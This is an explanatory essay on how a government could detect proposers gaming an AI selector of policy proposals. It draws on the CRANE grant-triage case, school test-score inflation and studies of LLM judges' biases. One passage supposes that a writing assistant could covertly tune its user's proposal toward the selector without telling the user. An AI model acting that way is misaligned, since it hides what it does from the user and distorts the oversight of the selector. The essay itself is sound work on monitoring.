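It can be hard to tell whether people knew about an AI selector when they wrote their proposals. One example is CRANE, a UKRI-funded network for cyber security research, which invited proposals for pilot projects in summer 2026, with about £580,000 to award. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any human saw them.

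CRANE had told applicants that it might use AI, but not that AI alone could reject them. In the call document of 15 June, CRANE (2026) wrote that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". In the same passage, it promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would decide the final ranking. In briefing slides that month, CRANE (2026) repeated that it might use AI tools in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The public web page for the call, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, had no such notice, though it asked applicants to download the supporting documents before submitting.

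Careful readers knew that an AI assessor might exist. They had the seven published criteria for the human reviewers and panel, but no account of how a tool would apply them. They also had no reason to think that half of the proposals would never reach a person. Some applicants may have missed the sentence mentioning an AI assessor. Others may have known UKRI's rules for assessors and expected human reviewers to read every proposal.

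In Study 6, Goergen and colleagues tested a similar notice by telling one group that an AI would assess them in the early stages and a human would make the final decision. In the ranking task, where lower scores mean a more analytical self-description, this group's median was 19, compared with 18 for people facing only an AI and 20 for people facing only a human. The human decision-maker weakened the effect but didn't remove it. CRANE's notice was vaguer because it described only what might happen, but applicants who read it could still have adjusted their proposals. Those proposals are therefore a poor reference sample, even though CRANE never fully disclosed the AI's role.

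After a backlash, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no result of the new review. A second review may be fairer, but it can't make the proposals blind, because applicants wrote them after the notice. If CRANE runs another call, its applicants will know much more about how an AI can affect their applications, so the 2026 proposals might serve as a partly blind baseline.

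Other funders describe the role of AI more openly. The Mitigation Action Facility's *Call for Projects 2026 concept phase now closed what happens next* explains that an AI-driven tool supports its initial screening, before staff and outside experts review the projects in more depth. That notice appeared after the deadline for first submissions, so it doesn't show by itself what applicants knew when they wrote their submissions. A government needs dated copies of the notices that authors saw before they submitted if it wants to use any archive as a reference sample.

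### A protocol for a new reference sample

When the government collects a new sample of proposals, it can control what authors see and record what they believe. The steps below adapt methods from the assessment experiments, and nobody has yet tested them on policy proposals.

1. Decide what the authors must be blind to. For strategic drift this is the existence of the selector. Write down in advance which comparison will count as the main one, such as "an AI will choose" against "people will choose".

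2. Recruit from the same population as the pool. If 30% of road-safety proposals come from consultancies, consultancies should write about 30% of the sample. Exclude anyone who has already submitted a proposal to the selector.

3. Give everyone the same question, background facts, word limit and deadline as in the real call. The sample can't show how proposals would differ without the selector if its authors answered an easier question.

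4. Offer genuine stakes. In the group with human judges, a real panel should choose a real scheme, with the same budget and the same chance of winning as in the AI group.

5. Get consent before assigning anyone to a group, and then assign people by lottery. Where authors work together or talk often, assign whole organizations or towns. Keep the workload equal, since the extra writing in Studies 5a and 5b caused many people to leave one group.

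6. Collect the finished proposals together with the time spent, the people involved and any use of writing assistants. Also count everyone who started but didn't submit. A group that loses its least confident authors will look more polished even if nobody changed a word.

7. Check for suspicion after submission, beginning with an open question such as "What do you think the organizers wanted to find out?" Then ask who the author thought would choose, on a scale from "only people" to "only an algorithm", and whether they believed that the competition was real. Goergen and colleagues used all three kinds of question in Study 4. The open question should come first, because a question about algorithms can create the suspicion it is meant to measure.

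8. Analyze everyone first, and then repeat the analysis without the people who suspected an AI. Suspicious authors may know more about technology or have more experience of public tenders, so leaving them out also changes the population.

Suspicion normally makes drift look smaller than it is. Suppose a share s of the reference authors suspect an AI and write exactly as if someone had told them about it. Then:

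measured shift = (1 − s) × true shift

Suppose the true shift is 0.25 and 40% of the reference authors suspect an AI. If suspicion has the same effect as knowledge, the measured shift is only 0.15, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true figure. The Equalture survey does not support such an exact correction, because suspicion was only weakly linked to reported changes in behaviour. It's safer to report the result with and without the correction.

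The sample also has to be fairly large. Goergen and colleagues calculated that Study 1 needed 506 people in two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Study 4 needed 1,464 to detect a difference of 0.15. Answering a questionnaire takes minutes, but writing a serious policy proposal may take days. At ten hours each, 506 proposals would take more than 5,000 hours, so a government may have to accept missing small shifts.

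### Concealment and disclosure

People who write road plans for a panel may feel used if they learn that the government also needed their work to monitor an AI. Some oppose letting an AI choose policies and wouldn't knowingly help it work. A consent form that leaves out this purpose gives them no chance to refuse. Citizens can also reasonably expect more openness from a government than from a psychology laboratory.

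On the other hand, telling authors about the selector first would spoil the sample, and withholding the information doesn't expose them to a decision by the selector. A compromise is to tell them truthfully that researchers will compare their proposals with others and may analyze them with software. The organizers would ask an ethics committee to approve this wording. Once the writing is over, they would explain the full purpose and let authors withdraw their text. If people who distrust AI write different policies from everyone else, their withdrawal would bias the sample, so the organizers should at least report how many people withdraw and from which groups.

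It would be much harder to justify telling authors that people will choose when in fact the selector will. The lie would deny them the chance to object to a decision that affects them. It would also damage later samples, because fewer people would believe a government that had already lied about who was choosing.

None of the designs requires such a lie. In Study 4, Goergen and colleagues truthfully told participants that their performance decided whether they entered a research pool. Researchers running a policy experiment with two real budgets can be equally honest about who chooses. But people writing for the human-judged group may not know that another group is writing for an AI, so they should get a full explanation afterwards.

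Using archived proposals doesn't require false statements, but it raises a confidentiality problem. UKRI's policy treats putting confidential material into generative AI tools as a breach of confidentiality and integrity. CRANE promised applicants that only its management team and peer reviewers would see their proposals. A government therefore needs permission or legal authority to have an AI score old submissions. Running the model on its own computers would reduce the risk of a leak, but the government would still need that permission or authority.

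Laws on disclosure mainly affect the pool. In June 2025 Goergen and colleagues gave three examples of laws that require organizations to disclose AI assessment. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for employment decisions, an Illinois act covers AI in video interviews, and the EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI more broadly. Whether these laws apply to a selector of policies would depend on their exact scope, because choosing a road scheme differs from assessing the person who proposed it. AI law has changed quickly since that list appeared, so an organizer would need to check the rules in force before each round.

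Even if no statute required it, a government would have a strong reason to tell the pool's authors that an AI may choose or reject their proposals. The CRANE notice was too vague to prevent a backlash, but authors still learned enough from it that their proposals could not serve as a blind sample. A duty to disclose AI decisions may not, however, cover authors in a reference sample if the selector never decides on their work.

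Being open with the pool about the selector will still make it harder to find authors who don't know about it, because the news will spread through conversation and the press. A government that plans to use a selector should collect its first reference sample before it announces the plan, through an ordinary competition in which people actually choose the winner.

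## When the reference sample stops being a fair comparison

A government that collects its reference sample before announcing the selector starts with a fair comparison, but later samples can make the comparison unfair in several ways. American schools have more than thirty years of experience with a similar problem. States attach rewards and penalties to their own tests, and researchers check the gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with few consequences for pupils or teachers. Pupils who have really learned more should do better on both tests, but if teachers have drilled them for the state test, much of the gain will not appear on NAEP.

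The parallel with policy proposals is incomplete. NAEP measures what pupils can do, whereas a reference sample shows only what people would have written, not whether the policies would work. Teachers also knew that NAEP existed but had little reason to prepare for it. Still, the arguments over these comparisons cover many of the faults that could spoil a reference sample.

### Gains that did not carry over

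Kentucky introduced a demanding state test, KIRIS, in the early 1990s. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared its results with NAEP in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores hardly changed. In mathematics, the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times those on NAEP. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

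The Texas results were similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the fourth graders of 1994 with those of 1998. Reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about the same as the national gain. The gap between black and white pupils also shrank on the state test, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly.

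Some of the progress was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years, well above the national trend, though the gains on the state test were larger. A good reference can therefore confirm part of a change while casting doubt on the rest.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Individual pupils' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with their scores on an open-ended mathematics test. For school averages, the correlation was 0.02, although the three other tests correlated well with each other (0.71 to 0.88). The schools were a small and unrepresentative sample, but this pattern would be expected if they differed in how hard they drilled pupils for the state test. In a proposal pool, consultancies might adapt to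 the selector while residents' groups do not, so it's worth comparing the pool with the reference sample separately for each type of author.

The gap between state tests and NAEP has persisted. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years. The paper describes this difference but doesn't say how much of it is score inflation.

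They also found that NAEP measures change imprecisely. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, and only about half of the variation between states in its two-year trends was real. Since 2015, the typical error of a NAEP trend was 0.046 standard deviations. Combining NAEP with the state results, after allowing for the state tests' bias, reduced that error to 0.022.

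A reference sample of a few hundred proposals would probably be noisy. A government could reduce the noise with a larger but less clean source, such as suggestions sent to a public website, if the two overlap often enough to estimate the website's bias.

### Different content or less effort

Defenders of the state tests had two other explanations for the missing gains. The first was that the state tests and NAEP covered different material, so pupils could have mastered the state's curriculum without doing better on NAEP.

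Koretz replied in Education Week (2008) that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that also matters. Kentucky's KIRIS test was based on the state's own standards and had some of the most serious inflation on record. He added that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test, such as its format or the topics it favours.

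In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), Brian Jacob tested the content explanation using individual exam questions. In 1996–97, Chicago began holding back low-scoring pupils and putting weak schools on probation. Jacob estimated that scores on the exam used for these decisions rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, with no comparable jump on a lower-stakes state exam. In mathematics, the share of correct answers on the higher-stakes exam rose by 3.9 percentage points for questions about basic skills, which it emphasized, and by 1.7 points for more complex ones.

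*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007), a later study of Texas, found that differences in skills and format could explain the extra gains on the state test in fourth grade but not in eighth grade. A policy experiment avoids most of these differences when every author answers the same question.

The other explanation was that pupils don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. In *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, Kiplinger and Linn (1993) checked this by placing 17 NAEP mathematics questions inside Georgia's own state test, where schools had more at stake. About 80,000 eighth graders answered either the first nine questions or the last eight. Compared with Georgia's NAEP results two years earlier, scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher on the first nine questions and 0.04 lower on the last eight, and the latter difference was not significant. The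 rise on the first nine may have other causes, since the pupils who took the state test had received two or three more months of teaching.

Jacob found signs of greater effort among Chicago pupils. Reading scores improved most on questions near the end of the exam, after allowing for difficulty, which suggests that pupils persisted longer. A similar check might work on policy proposals. If authors in the pool have simply worked harder, every part of a proposal that takes work should improve, including parts the selector ignores. If only the parts that raise the score improve, strategic drift is more likely.

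Low effort also matters less for changes than for levels. Klein and colleagues argue that if pupils always try a little less on NAEP, their lack of effort lowers every year's score by about the same amount and leaves the gains alone. For a feature of policy proposals, the corresponding calculation is

change in gap = (pool now − reference now) − (pool before − reference before)

Suppose road plans written for a competition averaged 12 pages before the selector arrived, and plans from unpaid volunteers averaged 7. If competition plans now average 15 pages and volunteer plans still average 7, the gap has grown from 5 pages to 8, so only 3 pages of it are new. This calculation fails if the difference in effort between the two groups has also changed, for example because AI tools have made long documents easy to produce.

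A human-judged competition with matching stakes avoids this correction, but it is expensive because the government has to fund a second road scheme that the selector did not choose. A cash prize would cost less, but it would attract people who want money more than a safer junction.

### When word gets around

A blind sample becomes harder to collect every year, and reference authors who know about the selector, or suspect there is one, make drift look smaller. Suppose the true shift in some feature is 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations over three rounds, while the share of reference authors who know about the selector rises from 10% to 40% to 70%. If those authors change their proposals as much as authors in the pool do, the measured shift will be 0.18, 0.18 and 0.12, so the drift will appear to shrink even though it has doubled.

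To keep the comparison fair, a government could recruit new authors for every round and ask them afterwards what they suspected. But by the third round, people who still haven't heard of the selector are unlikely to resemble people who write policy proposals. They may follow the news less or have less contact with government. The government could also recruit in a region where no selector operates, but that region's roads, laws and budgets will differ. Whichever source it uses, it should treat a shrinking gap as good news only if the share of authors who know about the selector has stayed low.

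A reference can also stop being a fair comparison when the stakes change. Jacob notes that before 1995 Chicago's schools had treated the state exam as the important one. Newspapers compared schools by their state exam results, and the city paid little attention to the exam that later became decisive. If teachers then shifted their preparation from the state exam to the other one, some of the difference between the two score trends would come from lost practice on the state exam. Similarly, a panel of human judges stops being a stable comparison for the selector if the panel's prize doubles or its members change.

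### When the selector's choices become normal

Authors can also start proposing what the selector rewards without knowing that it exists. If the selector has chosen roundabouts in three rounds, people see new roundabouts on their way to work, engineers learn to build them, and local papers report on how well they perform. People who are asked for a road-safety idea may then suggest a roundabout because that is what they now picture as a safety scheme.

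Both samples now contain more roundabouts, so comparing them hides the change. This change is neither strategic drift, because the author has no beliefs about the selector, nor background drift, because it would not have happened without the selector. The reference sample may still correctly show how far people are writing for the selector, but it no longer shows what they would propose if there had never been one.

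The change may be harmless, or even an improvement if the roundabouts save lives. But the selector's errors could build up. If it consistently misses the harm a certain design does to cyclists, and that design becomes the usual one, blind authors will propose it more often and the average hidden harm in the reference sample will rise.

A government can detect this by keeping its first reference sample and comparing every later one with it, but the difference will also include changes that would have happened without the selector. Sampling in towns that have not built any of the winning schemes gives a more up-to-date comparison. However, people in those towns travel and read about other towns, and the towns the selector passed over may already have had different problems.

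### Who agrees to take part

In Kentucky, the make-up of the reference group changed during the comparison. The state's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but according to the Hoover Institution, the share of pupils left out of the test also grew, from 4% to 10%. If those pupils would have scored badly, leaving them out would raise the average without anyone learning more.

The exclusions were a good reason to doubt Kentucky's gains, so a researcher compared the excluded fourth graders with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test. The researcher concluded that the gains were as large as first announced, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999).

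Reference samples of policy proposals will probably have the same trouble, since volunteers are not a cross-section of proposers. A retired engineer may enjoy writing a road plan for researchers, while a consultancy with plenty of paid work has no reason to. If consultancies write most of the thirty-year plans but stay out of the reference sample, the pool will seem to have drifted towards long horizons even if nobody has changed anything. Volunteers would also make the drift look too small if they liked technology and wrote with the same software as the most strategic proposers.

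Organizers who want the reference sample to have the same mix of authors as the pool may have to pay consultancies their normal fees. If some consultancies still refuse, organizers could follow the Kentucky method and look for their writing in older tenders or responses to public consultations. This takes money and staff time, and the organizers will never match authors on everything. For example, two residents' groups of the same size may differ in how angry they are about a junction.

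### A blind author with an assistant that shares the selector's taste

AI writing tools can bias the reference sample even when the people submitting proposals know nothing about the selector. If the selector and the writing assistant are both language models, they may favour similar phrasing, structure and perhaps policies. A resident who has never heard of the selector could ask an assistant to turn some notes about a dangerous crossing into a proposal, and submit something close to what the selector rewards.

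Language models seem to favour text written by language models in some settings. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between options such as consumer products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by people or models. The models tended to choose the options described by a model.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same experiments, suggests that choosing a selector from a different company than the popular assistants wouldn't be enough to avoid this. It found that models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. One company's selector could therefore favour proposals drafted with another company's assistant.

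In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human and AI judges scored stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, with no indication of who had written them. The AI judges strongly favoured the AI-written stories, and the human judges did not, so an AI judge's preference for AI text may not reflect better writing.

Evidence from literary style points the other way. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models comparing unlabelled texts chose the AI-written one 49.7% of the time, which is no preference. When the texts carried correct labels ("AI-authored" or "Human-authored"), the models chose the AI text only 39.6% of the time, and when the labels were swapped, they chose it 62.7% of the time. So the preference for AI text depends on the task, and a label can outweigh it. A government that asks authors whether they used an assistant should therefore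 keep the answers from the selector. Otherwise the answers could change the scores, and authors would learn to lie about using one.

None of these experiments used policy proposals. A government can run its own test fairly cheaply. It can take a few hundred older proposals, ask several assistants to rewrite them without changing the policy, and have the selector score both versions. If the scores rise, the selector is rewarding the rewriting. The test won't detect any effect assistants have on which policies people think of.

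### How assistants can hide drift

Assistants also make different people's work more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) draws on several experiments about this, including *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained further on human feedback. Essays became significantly more alike with the feedback-trained model but not with the basic one. Commercial assistants are also trained on human feedback, and an argumentative essay is fairly close to a policy proposal, so both samples seem likely to become somewhat less varied.

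The table gives an invented example, showing the share of road proposals with a thirty-year horizon, which the selector happens to like.

| What authors expect | Writing alone | Writing with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People will choose | 10% | 30% |
| The AI selector will choose | 25% | 36% |

Knowing about the selector raises the share of long plans by 15 percentage points when people write alone, but by only 6 when they use an assistant, because the assistant has already lengthened many of the plans. If everybody uses assistants, the ordinary comparison between authors who know about the selector and blind authors is 36% against 30%, a density ratio of 1.2. Compared with blind authors writing alone, the ratio is 3.6. If q = 0.1 and no other kind of proposal has grown faster, the expected hidden cost is at most 12 times that of the assisted blind sample and at most 36 times that of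 the unassisted one.

The right ceiling depends on which authors the government trusts. If people would have used assistants anyway, the rise from 10% to 30% is background drift, and comparing assisted samples correctly measures the remaining strategic drift. But the quantilizer's guarantee also requires blind proposals to be tolerable on average, which is less certain when the assistant and selector favor the same things. An assistant that overlooks the same harms as the selector will help people write high-scoring proposals in which those harms are common. Comparing assisted samples can't reveal this, because both contain the same fault.

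An assistant could tailor a proposal to the selector without telling its user, who may not know the selector exists. Many assistants can search the web, and one that looks up the government's call for road schemes may find articles about what the selector has chosen. Companies that sell proposal-writing software have an even stronger reason to tune it to the selector. Strategic behaviour would then enter the reference sample through the software, and asking the authors wouldn't reveal it.

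Organizers can reduce this risk by giving reference authors an assistant that has no internet access and finished training before the selector became public. However, this assistant will fall further behind the ones proposers use each year. If every reference author uses the same assistant, the reference sample may also become less varied than the pool. Some ordinary ideas would then be missing from the sample and look new in the pool, making the drift seem larger than it is.

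### Unassisted authors and old archives

The most informative remedy is an experiment that fills all four cells of the table. Organizers would randomly assign authors an expected chooser and, separately, whether they write with an assistant. Comparing the bottom row with the top gives the effect of knowing about the selector, and comparing the right column with the left gives the effect of the assistant. The difference between 15 and 6 shows how much of the strategic adjustment the assistant already makes.

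Such an experiment has to be large, because detecting a difference between two differences takes four times as many people as detecting a single difference of the same size, if the groups are equal in size and equally varied. Detecting a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would take 2,024 authors instead of 506, and at ten hours per proposal they would spend more than 20,000 hours writing. Asking for two-page outlines instead of full proposals would reduce that time.

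It is also hard to ensure that authors in the unassisted group don't use AI. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that 19 annotators could tell AI text from human text with 87.6% accuracy on average, across 16 datasets in nine languages. Because most authors in the unassisted group would be honest, annotators this accurate could still flag more honest authors than cheats. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 authors secretly use an assistant and the annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of text. They will flag about 88 cheats and 112 honest authors. Removing everyone they flag would cut the share of assisted proposals from 10% to about 1.5%, but it would also remove honest people who happen to write like an AI, which could bias the sample against long and orderly plans. Text from newer models may also be harder to spot.

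Supervised writing rooms would be more reliable, but authors can't consult colleagues or spend three weeks collecting crash data there, so their proposals will be thinner for reasons unrelated to AI. The organizers would need to have some authors use the assistant in the same kind of room, to separate the assistant's effect from the room's.

An archive from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 avoids the policing problem, because very few of its authors could have used a modern assistant. But by late 2026, even its newest proposals are four years old.

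Old baselines have also distorted school test results. In the 1980s, every American state seemed to score above the national average on commercial tests. Kiplinger and Linn describe research by Linn and colleagues that traced this partly to publishers comparing pupils with older, lower-scoring groups. If achievement has risen since the comparison group took the test, a state whose pupils are average today will look better than average. Comparing new road plans with an old archive can exaggerate drift in the same way.

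When assistants and general trends have pushed a feature towards what the selector rewards, comparisons with the current blind sample tend to understate drift, and comparisons with the archive tend to overstate it. The blind comparison leaves out whatever assistants have changed in both groups. The archive comparison counts that change as drift, along with several years of other changes. If thirty-year plans made up 10% of the archive, 30% of the current blind sample and 36% of the pool, knowledge of the selector probably accounts for about 6 of the 26 points between the archive and the pool. A small sample written this year without assistants can then show how much of the other 20 points comes from assistants.

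## Choosing what to measure in a proposal

To compare the pool with a reference sample, a government has to turn written policies into numbers. A road plan might be recorded as a score of 66, a cost of £4 million, a horizon of 30 years and a long list of facts about its wording. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare texts from language models, points out that text has no agreed units of variation and that no single measure captures all the ways texts can differ. A check for drift therefore needs several kinds of feature, chosen so that each can catch changes the others miss.

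### The selector's own score

The score is the easiest feature to measure because the selector already produces it. The government runs the selector on both the reference sample and the pool, then compares the average scores. This picks up any change that the selector rewards, including changes nobody thought to look for. But a higher average doesn't show what changed or whether the policies got better. The score also misses changes that don't affect it, such as mistaken attempts to please the selector.

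Scores from language models are noisy, as the study of 2,267 UK grant applications shows. Thelwall and colleagues gave models the "vision" and "approach" sections of applications to four calls from 2023. They had each model score each application five or ten times, using slightly different wordings of the same request, and averaged the results. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with average reviewer scores. Given two applications, it would score the one reviewers preferred higher between 57% and 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from differences among the reviewers, and the model saw only part of each application.

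Averaging removes some of the luck in a single run. Suppose a share ρ of the variation in single scores reflects real differences between proposals and the rest is independent noise. For an average of k scores, the share is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) had language models review six UK grant proposals repeatedly. The share was 0.14 when a model read the whole proposal at once and 0.50 when it reviewed the proposal in sections. By the formula, averaging ten whole-proposal scores would raise the share from 0.14 to about 0.62.

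But averaging can't remove a bias that every run shares, so a selector can be very consistent and still disagree with people. Thelwall and colleagues found that averaging ten scores instead of five raised the correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26.

Random noise mostly cancels out in the average of 500 proposals, so it affects the measurement of drift less than it affects which proposals reach the top tenth. The narrow range of the scores can also make a shift look smaller than it is. In one of the engineering calls, reviewers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. A rise of 0.1 points is small on a six-point scale, but it is about a third of a standard deviation for Gemma. The government should therefore express any shift in standard deviations of the selector's own scores in the reference sample.

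### Substance and style

Substance features describe what a policy would do. Four are directly relevant to hidden harm: who pays, who gains power, how easily a later government could reverse the policy, and how long it runs. Suppose a toll company offers to rebuild a junction in return for the right to set the tolls for thirty years. A person using a written coding guide would record that drivers pay, the company gains control over prices, cancelling would require compensation, and the deal lasts thirty years. A publicly run version might get the same score from the selector but very different codes.

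Two people should code each text separately so that the organizers can check how often the two agree. Neither should know which sample a text came from, so that their expectations about drift can't influence the result. This is slow, because at 20 minutes per proposal, two coders would need about 670 hours in total for 1,000 proposals. Coders will also miss anything the guide leaves out, and a clever author can mislead them by promising a review after five years without giving anyone the power to cancel the policy.

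Software can count style features in seconds. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) sorts them into families, including readability, emotion, parts of speech and lexical richness (roughly, how varied the vocabulary is). *BiasScope* (2026) suggests features closer to what a selector may reward. According to the paper, language models used as judges tend to favour novelty, detailed steps to act on, and long explanations, even ones that contain errors. It lists both a bias towards complex answers and a bias towards simple ones, so a government would have to test which its own selector has.

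Style features should catch rewording early, since wording is the easiest thing to change. They are nearly useless for detecting changes in substance, because a plan to ban private travel after dark can have the same sentence length and vocabulary as a plan for better street lights.

### Text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Real lists are long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a speed-camera plan becomes (0.9, 0.1), a speed-bump plan (0.8, 0.3) and a plan for cheaper bus fares (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the first two is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. The distance between the first and the third is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The two speed plans are close together even if they share few words.

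A government can average the lists in each sample and measure the distance between the two averages. It can also look for proposals in the pool that are unusually far from everything in the reference sample. These may be new kinds of proposal, and a single new kind can remove the quantilizer's bound.

Embeddings can therefore detect changes that no one thought to list. But readers can't interpret the individual numbers, so they can't tell from a gap between the averages whether the cause is new policies, new phrasing or a new writing assistant. Embeddings can also miss small edits with large consequences. Changing "the minister must consult" to "the minister may consult" shifts power to the minister, but it may barely change the numbers.

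### Does the change point towards the reward?

Once the features are numbers, the government can calculate in three steps whether the pool of proposals has moved in the direction the selector rewards.

1. Estimate b, the number of points the selector's score gains when a feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. A regression on the reference sample gives this estimate. The pool is a worse place to estimate it, because authors who write for the selector may change several features together.
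2. Find Δ, the feature's average in the pool minus its average in the reference sample.
3. Multiply the two for each feature and add up:

predicted change in score = b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + b₃Δ₃ + …

The table shows an invented example for road plans, which the selector scores out of 100.

| Feature | Reference average | Pool average | Δ | b | b × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in years | 12 | 17 | +5 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
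| Includes a cost table | 40% | 65% | +0.25 | +6 | +1.5 |
| Number of exemptions, such as for disabled drivers | 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Describes a visit to the site | 30% | 32% | +0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +4. The drop in exemptions adds to it because the selector marks plans down for having them. If the pool's average score is 63 and the reference sample's is 58, these features account for four points of the five-point difference. The fifth comes from a feature not on the list or from effects that a simple sum can't represent.

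The site visit is a comparison feature, one that doesn't affect the selector's choices. It takes effort, so it should become more common if authors are working harder. Its frequency has hardly changed, while the share of plans with a cost table has risen by about half a standard deviation. A general rise in effort is therefore a less likely explanation for the increase in cost tables.

A government can find a comparison feature by changing one thing in a proposal and having the selector score it again. Thorne and colleagues used a similar method to test which flaws AI reviewers detect. They made 42 kinds of damaging edit, such as inflating a budget or removing key staff, and checked whether the reviews criticized the damage. The average detection score, with half marks for partial answers, was 0.41 for edits that made the proposal fit the funding call badly and 0.06 for edits that made the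 text less clear. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the edits about fit changed the call document instead of the proposals. The reviewers never detected the removal of acronym explanations. Explained acronyms might be a good comparison feature, but the study tested comments more than scores and used only one family of models.

Editing also helps with the regression's main weakness. Plans with long horizons may score well because professional engineers wrote them, and the regression would then attribute the effect of the engineering to the horizon. If the selector rescores the same plan with only the horizon edited, any change in score is due to the horizon, provided the edited plan still makes sense.

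The total can also mislead because two large changes may cancel each other out, so the government should report every row. An average can stay at 12 years while a few hundred-year plans arrive and the rest get shorter. For features where extremes are dangerous, the share of proposals above some limit is also worth tracking. Even a large positive total doesn't show why the pool moved, because writing assistants may push proposals in the same direction.

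### What proposers believe the selector rewards

Strategic drift depends on beliefs. When Goergen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an algorithm, people presented themselves differently to it. The government therefore needs a second calculation that keeps each Δ but replaces b with the number of points proposers *think* the feature is worth.

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the selector rewards site visits. The share of plans describing one rises from 30% to 55%, and nothing else changes. The first calculation gives 0 × 0.25 = 0, which suggests no drift. If proposers believe a visit is worth 8 points, the second gives 8 × 0.25 = 2. The pool has drifted because of the selector, though toward something the selector doesn't reward. Site visits also no longer work as a comparison feature, because a comparison feature must have no effect on the selector's scores and proposers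 must believe it has none.

If instead the first total is large and the second is near zero, proposers probably weren't aiming at the reward. It is more likely that the change came from background drift or from an assistant that adapts proposals without telling its users.

Beliefs are harder to measure than scores. One method is to show proposers pairs of short plans that differ in a single feature and ask which the selector would score higher, and by how much. Asking before people write could plant ideas, and asking afterwards could lead them to justify what they did. The government should also analyze each type of author separately. If consultancies think a cost table gains 10 points and residents think it loses 10, the average belief may be close to zero even though both groups are adapting their proposals to the selector.

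### Software that describes the difference

A list of features covers only what its makers thought of. Researchers have built software that reads two collections of text and describes in plain language how they differ. Nobody appears to have used it on proposals written for an AI selector, but comparing two sets of proposals is the same task.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used two models to describe how two collections of texts differ. The first, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each collection and suggested differences, such as one collection being more about the military. The second checked each suggestion on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the best five. In a test on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described, the best version included a matching or close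 description among its five in 76% of cases. A smaller version reached 61%, and the same small model without special training or checking reached 7%.

A later test was much harder because it included a decoy. For *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues built 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. For example, the user might ask about topic when the more obvious difference was that one collection was in French. GPT-4 found the right difference in 27% of cases when its prompt included the user's goal and a second model checked its suggestions, but in only 5% without either. Today's models would probably do better, but decoys would still be a problem for policy proposals because the pool and the reference sample may also differ in date, authors and writing tools.

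Newer methods use sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that convert a dense list of numbers, such as an embedding, into a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. During training, the network learns to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries. This tends to make each entry stand for one recognizable idea, such as "mentions tolls". A language model can then name an entry by reading texts that score high on it.

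In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of 1,536 numbers, then used a regression to pick the entries that best predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. On summaries of congressional bills, where they knew the right answers, descriptions of these entries scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the same as the true answer, 0.5 means related and 0 means unrelated. On three real collections, 45 of their 60 descriptions still predicted the outcome in texts the method hadn't seen, compared with at most 24 for the older methods. With the selector's score as the outcome, the same method could suggest which features the selector rewards.

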